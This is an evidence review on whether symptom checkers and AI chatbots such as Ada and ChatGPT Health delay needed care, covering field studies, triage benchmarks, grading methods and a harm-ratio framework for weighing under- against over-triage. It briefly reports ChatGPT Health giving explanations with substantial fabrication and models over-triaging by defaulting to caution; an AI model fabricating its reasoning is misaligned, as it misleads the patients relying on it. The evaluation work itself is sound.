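Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, followed users of Ada from their first plan to the care they received. Their ESSENCE study took place at CUF, Portugal's largest private health care network, which had built Ada into its patient app. Adults who used Ada between November 2023 and October 2024 stated what care they planned to seek twice, once before answering its questions and once after reading its report. The app then offered services they could book, such as a video consultation.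 Researchers searched CUF's records for visits over the next 14 days and emailed a survey to everyone who had none.

The study enrolled 1,470 people, and the researchers learned what 721 of them did, 529 from records and 192 from the survey. Of the 717 who had also answered the question about their first plan, 41.0% did what they had planned, 28.9% chose less urgent care than planned, 17.2% chose more urgent care, and 13.0% had been unsure what to do.

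Three senior CUF doctors then judged which level of care was appropriate for each visit, without knowing what Ada had advised or what the patient had planned. Among 382 people who did not go to an emergency department, 29.8% had planned the appropriate level of care and 64.4% received it.

ESSENCE is much better than nearly all earlier studies because the researchers recorded what people did. Only 45% of people did what they said they would do after reading the report, so a study that stops at that stated plan, as Winn and colleagues' does, would have been wrong about more than half of them.

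But Ada's advice may explain little of the improvement. Among 363 people with ratings for both plans, the share with an appropriate plan rose only from 30.0% before the report to 35.3% after it. Most of the gain came later, when the app displayed services to book and people had time to think, feel better or feel worse. Cotte and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the advice from that of a convenient booking button. Without a control group, they also can't tell how many people would have changed their plans without the app.

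The doctors worked from notes of the actual visit, so they presumably knew which kind of doctor the patient had seen. If a GP had dealt with the problem, they may have been more inclined to judge that a GP was the right choice. This would favor the care people received over the care they had planned.

### Did ESSENCE find any delay?

Most of the 28.9% who chose less urgent care probably swapped a specialist for a GP. The study ranks a specialist as more urgent than a GP, so a woman who planned to see a dermatologist in three weeks but saw a GP the same afternoon would count as choosing less urgent care. Specialist visits fell from 49.7% of plans to 29.8% of actual care, while GP visits rose from 16.3% to 42.1%. The share who managed at home hardly changed. Cotte and colleagues report where people went but not how soon they went, so the study doesn't directly measure delay.

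Ninety-six of the 717 people (13.4%) had planned an emergency visit, but 152 (21.2%) made one, although the paper's discussion lists reduced emergency visits among the benefits. The doctors judged 95 of 132 emergency visits appropriate, and 54 of those 95 were by people who had not planned to go. If Ada's report prompted those visits, it brought in people who might otherwise have come late, which is the opposite of false reassurance. But some may have become sicker during the two weeks, and a few could have gone late because the report calmed them at first.

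The rise may also be smaller than it looks, because emergency visits at CUF were recorded automatically, while people who stayed home were counted only if they answered an email. If none of the 749 people whose behavior is unknown went to an emergency department, the share who went would be about 10%, close to the share who had planned to.

The 96 people who had planned an emergency visit are the most relevant to false reassurance. Thirty-seven of them went elsewhere or stayed home. The doctors could rate 29 of these cases and judged that 27 had not needed emergency care. Of the remaining two people, one had pneumonia and the other a suspected wrist fracture. Ada had told both to seek emergency care, but they saw a GP and a specialist instead, so its advice did not falsely reassure either of them. This is mildly encouraging, but ESSENCE has only two known cases of people who planned an emergency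 visit, needed it and didn't make it, which is far too few to estimate a rate.

Cotte and colleagues also compared later emergency care in two groups. Of the 207 people who chose less urgent care than planned, five (2.4%) later needed observation in an emergency department. Of the 132 who went straight to an emergency department, 13 (9.8%) had to return. They present this as a safety check for people who gave up a planned emergency visit, but only 37 people had done so. The 207 appear to be everyone who stepped down from any plan, including all those who swapped a specialist for a GP. People who go straight to an emergency department are also usually sicker, so they would be likely to need more emergency care afterward regardless of how good Ada's advice was. A useful comparison group would be people who planned an emergency visit and never saw Ada's report.

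The people most likely to suffer from false reassurance are largely missing from the study. The doctors could not rate the 50 people known to have managed at home because there was no visit to review. Cotte and colleagues suggest that most of these decisions were probably appropriate, so leaving them out makes the results look worse than they are. That may be true of most of the 50, but a person who stayed home with an early heart attack would also be in this group.

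Enrollment removed many more users because it required them to share their report with a CUF doctor, and someone who has just decided to stay home has little reason to do that. Among all 16,158 people who completed an assessment, the share planning to manage at home rose from 13.7% to 16.9% after the report. Among those who enrolled, it stayed at about 7%. So the shift toward staying home occurred mostly among people the researchers did not follow.

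Ten of the 11 authors work for Ada Health or CUF, and the doctors who rated the visits worked for CUF. An Ada employee carried out the analysis, and a CUF team independently checked it. A German government ministry funded the study. Both companies benefit if readers conclude that the app guides people safely, and the abstract and discussion support that conclusion more strongly than the data do. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, and the paper reports most of the weaknesses above.

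A similar American study has the same gap. *Using AI-based virtual triage to improve acuity-level alignment of patient care seeking* (Gellert, Garber and colleagues, 2024) compared planned and actual care in 8,088 sessions at a Massachusetts medical group that used a symptom checker from the company Infermedica. When the program recommended more urgent care than the patient had planned, 95% of patients followed the advice, compared with 54% when it recommended less urgent care. This difference should limit false reassurance, since people seem more willing to believe a warning than reassurance.

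However, 30 patients who had planned to go to an emergency department read that they needed less urgent care, and 24 of them chose less urgent care. Thirty is a small number, but a wrong answer could be dangerous in these cases, and the study did not assess whether the patients needed emergency care. It also had no control group, and everyone who wrote it worked for Infermedica, the medical group or the group's parent organization.

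### A randomized trial of online advice

The *Internet Doctor* trial, reported in *Primary care randomised controlled trial of a tailored interactive website* (Little, Stuart and colleagues, 2016), recruited 3,044 adults from 35 general practices in southern England. Half, chosen at random, were given access to a website about coughs, colds and other respiratory infections, and the rest formed a control group. Users answered questions about their symptoms. The website gave self-care advice to those with mild symptoms, told those with worse ones, such as a prolonged fever, to call a nurse helpline, and told those with chest pain or reduced consciousness to get medical help at once. It also included safety-netting advice.

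The researchers later found that they had mislabeled some follow-up data and published new figures in a *Correction* (2017). Over 24 weeks, people with access to the website reported seeing a doctor in 16.3% of their infections, compared with 20.0% in the control group (adjusted risk ratio 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.95). They called the nurse helpline more often, in 2.5% of infections compared with 1.3%. Because access was assigned at random, the control group gives a fair estimate of what people would have done without the website. Online symptom advice can therefore make people less likely to see a doctor. The proportional drop is about as large as the drop in return visits after the diagnostic tests that Rolfe and Burton reviewed.

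There is some doubt even about that, because participants knew which group they were in and reported their own visits. According to their medical records, 13.0% of the website group and 13.9% of the control group had seen a doctor, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The records miss some contacts, so neither the records nor the self-reports are clearly better.

Hospital admissions were rarer among people with access to the website, 1 of 765 against 8 of 823, and Little and colleagues conclude that its advice did not increase admissions by delaying care. People with access did have about half a day more of moderately bad symptoms per infection. The researchers suspect that the site's encouragement to take ibuprofen caused this, since the difference shrank when they accounted for who had read the pages about it.

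Nine admissions are weak evidence for that conclusion. Admissions are also an unreliable sign of delay, because they miss people who stay home with pneumonia and recover slowly, and may include people who sought care promptly and were admitted as a precaution. Most respiratory infections get better without a doctor, so most of the missing visits probably weren't needed. The same proportional drop in visits for chest pain or sudden weakness could be much more serious.

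### Studies of people already at the hospital

Several research teams have tested symptom checkers on patients in emergency departments, where doctors can establish what was wrong with each person. These studies show who needed urgent care, which the Massachusetts data do not. But the patients had already come in for care, so the advice could no longer delay their arrival.

In the largest of these studies, *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* (2024), Meer, Rahm and colleagues asked 2,543 patients at a hospital in Baden, Switzerland, to enter their symptoms into a program called SMASS. Neither the patients nor the doctors who assessed the cases saw its recommendation at that stage. A doctor first read each patient's reported symptoms and set a range of acceptable triage levels. SMASS's recommendation fell below that range in 210 cases (8.3%).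 Two more doctors reviewed those cases and agreed that SMASS had under-triaged 50 of them. Five doctors then judged whether the advice in these 50 cases had put the patient's life or health at risk. A majority thought it had in four cases, but in no case did all five think so.

Meer and colleagues conclude that SMASS is safe, with an upper confidence limit for hazardous under-triage of 0.12% if all five doctors on a review panel must agree on the danger, or 0.36% if a majority is enough. The procedure contributed a lot to these low figures, because a case reached the panel only if three other doctors had all found the advice unacceptable. Requiring agreement is reasonable because doctors often disagree about triage, but it can only lower the count. The percentages are also shares of all patients, including those with sore knees and colds, so they don't give the risk for a patient with a serious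 illness. The study's first author founded and runs SMASS's maker, although independent researchers ran the trial and analyzed the data.

Ada did much worse in a German comparison. *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department* (Knitza, 2024) covers 437 patients in Erlangen who each used both programs, in random order, without seeing the suggestions. Only Ada gave triage advice. It triaged 34% of patients correctly, over-triaged 53% and under-triaged 13%, judged against two doctors' later ratings of how urgent each case had been. Ada's list of possible causes omitted a potentially life-threatening diagnosis for 13% of patients, and Symptoma's did for 14%.

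The overall under-triage rate of 13% understates the problem for patients with emergencies. Ada directed 86 of these 117 patients to emergency care and under-triaged the other 31, or 26%. Most patients in the study had less urgent conditions, so under-triage could not have been as dangerous for them.

The Swiss and German results differ partly because their methods differed. The first Swiss doctors to review the cases found under-triage in 8% of them, not far from the German 13%, and later rounds of review brought the figure close to zero. Meer and colleagues also cite *Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App* (Cotte, Mueller and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study in which Ada under-triaged 34 of 378 emergency department patients, 20 of whom (5.3% of the total) were in potential danger.

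Meer and colleagues argue that their results should hold for people at home, who tend to be less ill. But people who have decided to go to the hospital may also describe their symptoms differently. A man who might call his chest pain mild on Sunday evening, hoping that it's nothing, is likely to report it in full after an hour in a waiting room. These studies also exclude, by design, anyone who read a reassuring answer at home and stayed there.

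The AKUSYM trial, published in 2025, can't show whether symptom checkers delay care because everyone in it had already arrived for care and was about to see a doctor. Schmieding and colleagues randomly assigned walk-in patients at three emergency care sites in Berlin either to use Ada before seeing the doctor or to receive usual care. The main outcome was how satisfied patients were with their interaction with the doctor. The 173 patients who used Ada scored an average of 78.5 out of 100, and the 190 who didn't scored 80.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Anxiety didn't clearly differ between the groups either.

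### How much of this evidence concerns people who needed care?

Very little of the evidence directly tests whether online symptom checkers delay needed care. In the emergency department studies, doctors knew which patients needed urgent care, but the advice couldn't affect whether those patients came. In ESSENCE and the Massachusetts study, the advice could affect whether people sought care, but there was no control group, and doctors assessed hardly any of the people who stayed away. The *Internet Doctor* trial compared behavior against a proper control group, but most participants were not very ill. A randomized experiment by Kopka and colleagues compared lay people's decisions with and without a symptom checker, but the cases were hypothetical.

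A rough calculation shows how uncertain the effect is. Suppose 1,000 people at home have a medical emergency and consult a symptom checker that gives 26% of them advice that is too mild, as Ada did in Erlangen. If half of those 260 people had been about to go to the hospital, and four in five of that half chose less urgent care because of the advice, as 24 of 30 did in Massachusetts, the advice would hold back 104 people. If only one in ten had been about to go, and two in five of those chose less urgent care, it would hold back about 10. The studies so far are compatible with either number, and also with the advice leading a larger number of people to go to the hospital sooner, which may account for some of the unplanned emergency visits in Portugal.

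Even the 26% is a guess for a chatbot, because a chatbot doesn't ask Ada's questions or use Ada's library. Evaluators have to measure how often it under-triages emergencies before they can estimate how many people it holds back from seeking care.

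## Grading the urgency advice that AI systems give

To grade a chatbot's advice, evaluators write vignettes, which are short patient cases, and decide how urgent each one is. Then they give the cases to the chatbot, convert its replies into triage levels, and count how often the advice is too urgent or not urgent enough. This grading is easy enough to repeat whenever a company updates its model, but a choice at any step can change the result greatly.

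The best-known example is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), the February study mentioned earlier. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began entering cases into the tool on January 9, two days after OpenAI launched it. Their study log gives the underlying model as gpt-5-mini in its "thinking" mode. They collected 960 responses to 60 vignettes and found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged clear emergencies 51.6% of the time. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), describes this as more than half of the cases that required emergency care. That description is easy to misread because the figure is based on only two medical conditions.

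### Writing the vignettes

The researchers wrote each of 30 scenarios in two versions. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added objective data such as vital signs and lab results. They ran all 60 versions under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether something made it hard to get care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

The 960 responses are weaker evidence than 960 independent ones would be, because the added details rarely changed the answer. The 16 responses to a vignette were often near-copies, as one of the journal's reviewers pointed out to Ramaswamy and colleagues. Only two of the 15 scenarios with a single correct answer were emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). Each had two versions tested under 16 conditions, which gave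 64 responses in total, and 33 of those were wrong. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. In every one, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which would delay emergency care, but it never told these patients to stay home.

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of an inhaler. ChatGPT Health often noted the warning signs, then pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The five ketoacidosis errors all came from the version with lab results, where ChatGPT Health called findings such as normal potassium reassuring.

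When a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers tested four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is the rate for emergencies in general, because the researchers didn't sample the scenarios from emergencies that people actually describe to chatbots. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health recognizes classic emergencies but misses those where the danger depends on how the illness is progressing. That is plausible, but two scenarios are too few to establish it, and OpenAI may have updated the model before the second test on January 27.

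The remarks by friends and relatives had a smaller effect than the published odds ratio of 11.7 suggests. That figure comes from edge cases, where the doctors had accepted either of two neighboring triage levels. In these cases, ChatGPT Health's answer differed from its baseline in 32 of 240 responses when someone had played down the symptoms and in 8 of 240 when nobody had. Only 21 of those 40 changes were toward less urgent care, and 3 of the 480 responses fell below the lowest acceptable level. In urgent cases with one correct answer, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (15 of 112) than without it (20 of 112), but the difference could be due to chance. There is little sign that the remarks made the answers less safe, although they did make them less stable.

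The vignettes also gave exact durations and orderly histories, unlike what patients type. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a chatbot is unlikely to do better with real users' incomplete accounts. They may be right, but a real user can also answer questions. For example, the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette leaves out a blood sugar reading, which someone with known diabetes could usually take at home.

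It is hard to rewrite cases in a patient's voice without changing them. For a replication reported in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to rewrite all 60 vignettes without adding or removing facts. A doctor with emergency experience checked the rewrites and found that eight had changed the content or the apparent urgency, so the researchers replaced those.

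### Setting the reference triage level

Three doctors independently assigned an urgency level to each of Ramaswamy and colleagues' vignettes, then settled any differences. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. However, one of the three had compiled the clinical guidelines that all of them used. Their agreement shows that the guidelines give a clear answer, but it doesn't necessarily show that other doctors would agree.

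In 12 edge cases, including suspected appendicitis and a possible mini-stroke, the grading also accepted two levels of urgency, either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health recommended one of the two in 99.5% of its responses to these cases. If the doctors had required the emergency department for some of them, as they did for asthma, the under-triage count could have been much higher.

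The asthma label is disputed, because the doctor who checked the replication's vignettes did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer. If "within 24 to 48 hours" were also accepted for asthma, the error count would fall from 33 of 64 to 5 of 64. But waiting that long is hard to defend in the version with objective data, where the patient has low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, signs that breathing may be about to fail. The objection is stronger for the symptoms-only version, and accepting the less urgent answer only there would leave 18 errors, or 28%.

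Some of the responses graded as over-triage are debatable too, because many people would want their own chatbot to be that cautious. For a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, the reference answer was to monitor it at home, but ChatGPT Health recommended something more urgent in 31 of 32 responses. It also recommended the emergency department in 22 of 32 responses for a patient with sudden weakness on one side of the face. The reference diagnosis was Bell's palsy, which is usually harmless, but the same symptom can be a sign of stroke.

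Reference answers are only as reliable as the judgments of the people who set them. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) report in *ALLMTS* that five expert triage nurses matched the reference in 94.4% of cases on a set of 50 telephone-triage scenarios, after two nurse editors had reviewed each scenario and discarded or revised any they disagreed on. A system that scores 98% on such a set is not clearly better than one that scores 94%, because some of the remaining errors are disagreements about the answer key. Evaluators should publish how often their judges disagreed on each case and recalculate the error rates without the contested cases.

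### Choosing the prompt format

Ramaswamy and colleagues used a strict template to prompt ChatGPT Health. They instructed it to use only the information in the message, explain itself in at most 150 words, state its confidence, and choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question. The researchers did not test any other wording.

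OpenAI objected mainly to this step. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). The company told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that it was still improving the product before a wider release. It also said it continually updates the model, according to Pulse Today. The point about conversation is fair, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health would have done better if patients had answered follow-up questions.

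Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the format matters. They gave the same 60 vignettes, without the added remarks or changes of race and gender, to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received the cases in the original wording and in a patient's voice, and answered both with a letter and in free text.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
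|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with full template | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed between formats, but under-triage of the emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. It was highest in the format closest to ordinary use, which counts against the explanation that having to choose a letter caused the original result. The same researchers had found the opposite in an earlier experiment with their own asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Gemini models showed a similar pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

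In a second paper, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, published in May, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this effect inside three small open models. They used the 60 vignettes with the same combinations of wording and answer format, but with the patient-voice rewrites from before the doctor's corrections. With those rewrites, the models made the following errors.

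| Model | Letter: under-triage | Letter: over-triage | Free text: under-triage | Free text: over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

The smallest model under-triaged much more when it had to choose a letter, Qwen somewhat more, and the larger Gemma less. The order of the options caused part of the smallest model's problem. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which level, its accuracy with letters rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its 71.7% in free text.

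The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect emergencies from the models' internal activity. The classifiers separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in either format while a model was processing the case. They did worse just before the model produced an answer letter, and for Qwen they did no better than chance at that point. This suggests that the models pick up information about urgency but partly lose it when choosing an answer. However, the evidence is only correlational, and altering the relevant activity in the smallest model changed at most 2 of its 60 answers.

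The May paper doesn't establish how much of the 51.6% the format explains, because its models are far smaller than those behind consumer chatbots and the effect changes direction between them. The larger replication shows that 51.6% isn't a stable property of chatbots in general, but it didn't include ChatGPT Health either. In the study's own data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their plain form (25%), compared with 17% for the six models given the same prompt. The small number of scenarios and the disputed asthma label are better-supported reasons to doubt the headline figure than the use of letters.

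### Turning free text into a triage level

Free-text answers are closer to what users see, but a grader has to decide which urgency level each one recommends. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues used two language models as graders, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any advice about what to do if the patient's condition changed. Their grades differed on 11.5% of answers to the patient-voice cases.

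The 50% under-triage in free text came largely from this step. The judges gave every under-triaged answer a C, for care within 24 to 48 hours. But in the symptoms-only asthma case, the models had typically advised going to an urgent care clinic or emergency department the same day, within hours. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges had to choose between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", and they chose the later one. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. When the models received the same message but could answer with only one letter, they chose the emergency department every time. The models produced each answer separately, so differences in the advice itself may also explain some of the gap.

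About 60% of free-text answers gave conditional advice of this kind. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test published in August, has an explicit rule for such advice. It uses 500 cases built from medical dialogues and consultations, each revealed in up to three stages. At every stage, a grading model assigned the chatbot's answer to one of four actions: ask for more information, self-care or monitoring, nonurgent care, or urgent care. Urgent care includes same-day care, so the asthma answers above would have counted as correct.

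Under this rule, a conditional warning changes the urgency level only if the patient already has the symptom it names. If a chatbot tells a man with a sore shoulder to rest and to call an ambulance if he gets chest pain, the answer counts as self-care. If he has already mentioned chest pain, the correct label is urgent care, and an answer that only tells him to rest is under-triage. This is a sensible way to treat safety-netting, because an answer that misses a current emergency should be marked wrong even if it warns about later symptoms. Only a study of users can show whether they would notice the warning and act on it.

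Hua and colleagues give the example of someone who writes only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do. GPT-5.5 advised sitting down and sipping water, then gave a long list of symptoms that should prompt a 911 call. It asked its questions only at the end, and a dizzy person could easily stop reading before reaching them. The right response was to ask those questions and include a brief safety warning.

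GPT-5.5 graded the answers, although it had also helped write the cases and was one of the models under test. Two human reviewers checked 120 of its labels. One agreed with 95% of them and the other with 85%, though each agreed with the grader at least 95% of the time on whether an answer recommended urgent care. The reviewers found no sign that the grader favored OpenAI's models, but the sample was too small to rule out a slight preference. A length limit may also have affected about 14% of responses to plain patient messages, possibly cutting off late recommendations.

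### Counting errors by direction

In the ChatGPT Health study's supplementary data, 35.2% of answers were correct and 64.8% were over-triage for cases where the patient could safely monitor the problem at home. Some reports correctly give the error rate for these non-urgent cases as about 65%, but others give it as 35%. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) presents 35% and 48% as error rates for non-urgent and emergency cases, but both are accuracy rates.

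The 64.8% also combines two different results. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34.4% of the home-care responses when it had objective data and 95.3% when it didn't. Most people at home don't have lab results to type in, so the higher figure is closer to ordinary use. The over-triage was mild, though. Healthcare Brew reports that ChatGPT Health suggested steps such as booking an appointment and did not send these patients to the emergency room. It did send patients there in 35 of the 160 responses where the reference answer was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

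The choice of denominator matters for under-triage too, as it did for Ada in Erlangen. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 43 of its 480 responses (9.0%) to cases with a single correct answer, but in 51.6% of its responses to emergencies. The rate among people who need urgent care, reported separately for each condition, is more useful for measuring false reassurance.

CARE-Bench shows why one overall score isn't enough. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 stages kept out of development. They gave each model only the patient's words, then repeated the test with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of the stages that needed urgent care, down from 15.7%. But it also recommended professional care at 56.9% of the stages where the right action was self-care, monitoring or asking for more information, up from 43.1%. Claude Opus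 4.7 missed 19.6% of urgent stages without the instruction and 13.7% with it. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medicine, missed 86.3% without it and 56.9% with it. There were only 51 urgent stages, so small gaps between models mean little.

Janiszewski and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 also over-triaged more often than it under-triaged. Working alone on 566 telephone-triage scenarios, it matched the reference in 47% of cases and over-triaged 44%, leaving about 9% under-triaged. The accuracy figures aren't comparable with those from the ChatGPT Health study because GPT-5.2 had to choose among many more levels of care than that study's four. To decide whether a model with fewer missed emergencies but more needless visits is better, an evaluator has to count the two kinds of error separately and weigh how bad each one is.

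Scoring triage levels also misses some dangerous failures. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in only 1 of 64 responses to psychiatric cases with a single correct answer. But when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without objective data, ChatGPT Health showed its crisis-line banner for only four of the 14 vignettes. The banner appeared more reliably for one patient with no method in mind than for most patients who had thought of one. In a separate study, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health was 84.6% accurate, but that 69.2% of its explanations contained substantial fabrication.

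### Cases that unfold over several messages

OpenAI's defense depends on the conversation correcting a poor first answer, which requires the chatbot to ask for missing information and then use the reply. CARE-Bench casts doubt on whether chatbots will ask. When asking for more information was the right action, the 11 models did so only 19.0% of the time on average, or 33.5% with the short instruction. Most often they recommended a nonurgent appointment instead. A person who gets an answer straight away may never mention the symptom that would have changed it.

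*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) casts doubt on the second part. The researchers gave six models conversations between emergency department nurses and patients, a portion at a time, and asked for an urgency level after each portion. The chief complaint, the main reason the patient gives for coming, usually comes out in the first four turns. Removing those turns changed the models' answers throughout the conversation, while removing later ones made almost no difference. The models could pick out warning signs from the later turns when asked, but their urgency ratings didn't improve as the evidence came in.

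The researchers also let the models choose when to commit to an urgency level, and compared them with three clinicians on 50 of the simulated conversations. The clinicians waited longer, and their agreement with the reference ranged from 0.887 to 0.943 on a scale where 1 is perfect and larger mistakes lower the score more. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.295. GPT-5.5 scored 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.215. All six models under-triaged the most urgent cases at every point in the conversation.

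If this applies to consumer chatbots, someone who first mentions "a bit of wheezing" and only later says they have used an inhaler four times could get advice suited to the first message. But it may not apply. Emergency nurses use a scale that depends partly on how many tests and treatments a patient will need, which isn't what a person at home is asking about. In CARE-Bench, average accuracy was higher at the final stage of a case (59.2%) than across all stages (46.5%), although the final stages contained a different mix of cases.

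Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which evaluators write the patient's answers in advance, let the chatbot ask its questions, and grade only its final advice. Evaluators would need to run the test on the current version of each product, because the error rates in the studies above may not hold for later models. The newest general-purpose models in those studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

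## Weighting under-triage against over-triage

Suppose 10,000 people describe their symptoms to a chatbot, and 200 of them need urgent care. System A misses 50% of those 200 and over-triages 35% of the other 9,800, while System B misses 10% and over-triages 65%. Developers face a similar choice whenever an update makes a model more cautious.

The usual measure, accuracy, is the share of people who get the right advice. The table compares A and B with two programs that ignore symptoms.

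| Program | Urgent cases caught (of 200) | Needless urgent advice (of 9,800) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 3,430 | 64.7% |
| System B | 180 | 6,370 | 36.1% |
| Sends everyone to urgent care | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% |
| Never advises urgent care | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |

The most accurate program misses every emergency. A missed heart attack and a needless visit each count as one error when accuracy is calculated, and emergencies are so rare here that missing all of them lowers accuracy by only two percentage points.

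Under-triage alone is no better as a measure. A program that sends everyone to urgent care gets a perfect score, but its advice is useless because it doesn't depend on the person's symptoms. A developer judged only on under-triage could improve its score by adding "go to the emergency department" to every reply.

### The harm ratio

To choose between A and B, we have to decide how bad a missed case is compared with a needless visit. The harm ratio, R, is the number of needless urgent visits we judge to be as bad as one missed urgent case. At R = 50, sending 50 people to the hospital needlessly is as bad as missing one emergency.

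A rule for advising a single person follows from R. Let p be the probability that the person needs urgent care, and count a needless visit as 1 unit of harm and a missed case as R units. Urgent advice does harm only if the person turns out not to need it, so its expected harm is 1 − p. Milder advice does harm only if the person does need urgent care, so its expected harm is pR. Urgent advice is therefore better when

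1 − p < pR, or equivalently p > 1/(1 + R)

The threshold is 50% when R is 1, 20% when R is 4, about 9% when R is 10, and about 2% when R is 50. A man with a 95% chance of a strained muscle and a 5% chance of a heart attack should go to the hospital if R is above 19. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer to make the same point about AI systems, that two patients with the same probability of disease may need opposite advice if a miss would be much worse for one of them.

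The rule also works in reverse, giving R from a person's threshold. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, describe a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. They suggest that most men's thresholds lie between 10% and 40%, which corresponds to an R between 9 and 1.5. R should probably be much higher for chest pain, because a visit to the emergency department is usually less unpleasant than a biopsy and a missed heart attack can kill within hours.

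### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to compare prediction models by their clinical consequences, using only the data from the test itself. For each model, they calculate

net benefit = (true positives − false positives / R) / number of people

Here a true positive is a person who needs urgent care and is advised to seek it, and a false positive is a person who gets the same advice without needing it. The method repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds, each corresponding to a value of R, and compares every model with treating everyone and treating no one. The method also works for a chatbot that gives a triage level instead of a probability. The chatbot's true and false positives stay the same at every R, and only the weight on the false positives changes.

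For the hypothetical systems, the net benefit per 10,000 people is as follows.

| Program | R = 20 | R = 50 | R = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | −71.5 | 31.4 | 82.9 |
| System B | −138.5 | 52.6 | 148.2 |
| Sends everyone | −290.0 | 4.0 | 151.0 |
| Never advises urgent care | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A different program is best in each column, and comparing the programs in pairs shows where the order changes. B catches 80 more urgent cases than A but gives 2,940 more people needless urgent advice, or about 37 for each extra case, so B is better than A when R exceeds about 37. Sending everyone catches 20 more cases than B but leads to 3,430 more needless visits, or about 172 for each extra case, so it is better than B only when R exceeds about 172.

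A needlessly advises about 34 people to seek urgent care for every case it catches, and B about 35, so both are worse than never advising urgent care if R is below about 34. A is the best choice only if R is between about 34 and 37. Someone who prefers A because it seems less alarmist should probably prefer a program that never advises urgent care, or look for a better system.

These figures are calculated as if everyone follows the advice, but not all real users do. The cut-offs would stay the same if an equal share of people followed urgent advice from each system. A system that never advises urgent care is also different from having no chatbot, because many people without one would go to the hospital on their own.

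### The share of users who need urgent care

The cut-offs depend heavily on how many users need urgent care. For any two systems where one is more cautious, the cut-off is

R = (increase in over-triage rate / decrease in under-triage rate) × (people who don't need urgent care / people who do)

For A and B, this is (0.30 / 0.40) × (9,800 / 200), or 36.75. The table gives the results when the same two systems serve groups with more or fewer emergencies.

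| Conclusion | 1,000 in 10,000 need urgent care | 200 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats never advising urgent care | R above 6.3 | R above 34.3 | R above 349 |
| B beats A | R above 6.8 | R above 36.8 | R above 374 |
| Sending everyone beats B | R above 31.5 | R above 171.5 | R above 1,747 |

At R = 50, sending everyone to urgent care is best in the first group, B is best in the middle group, and never advising urgent care is best in the last. The best choice changes because the mix of patients differs between groups, while R stays the same. The same chatbot could therefore be too cautious with questions about colds and not cautious enough with questions about chest pain in people over 60.

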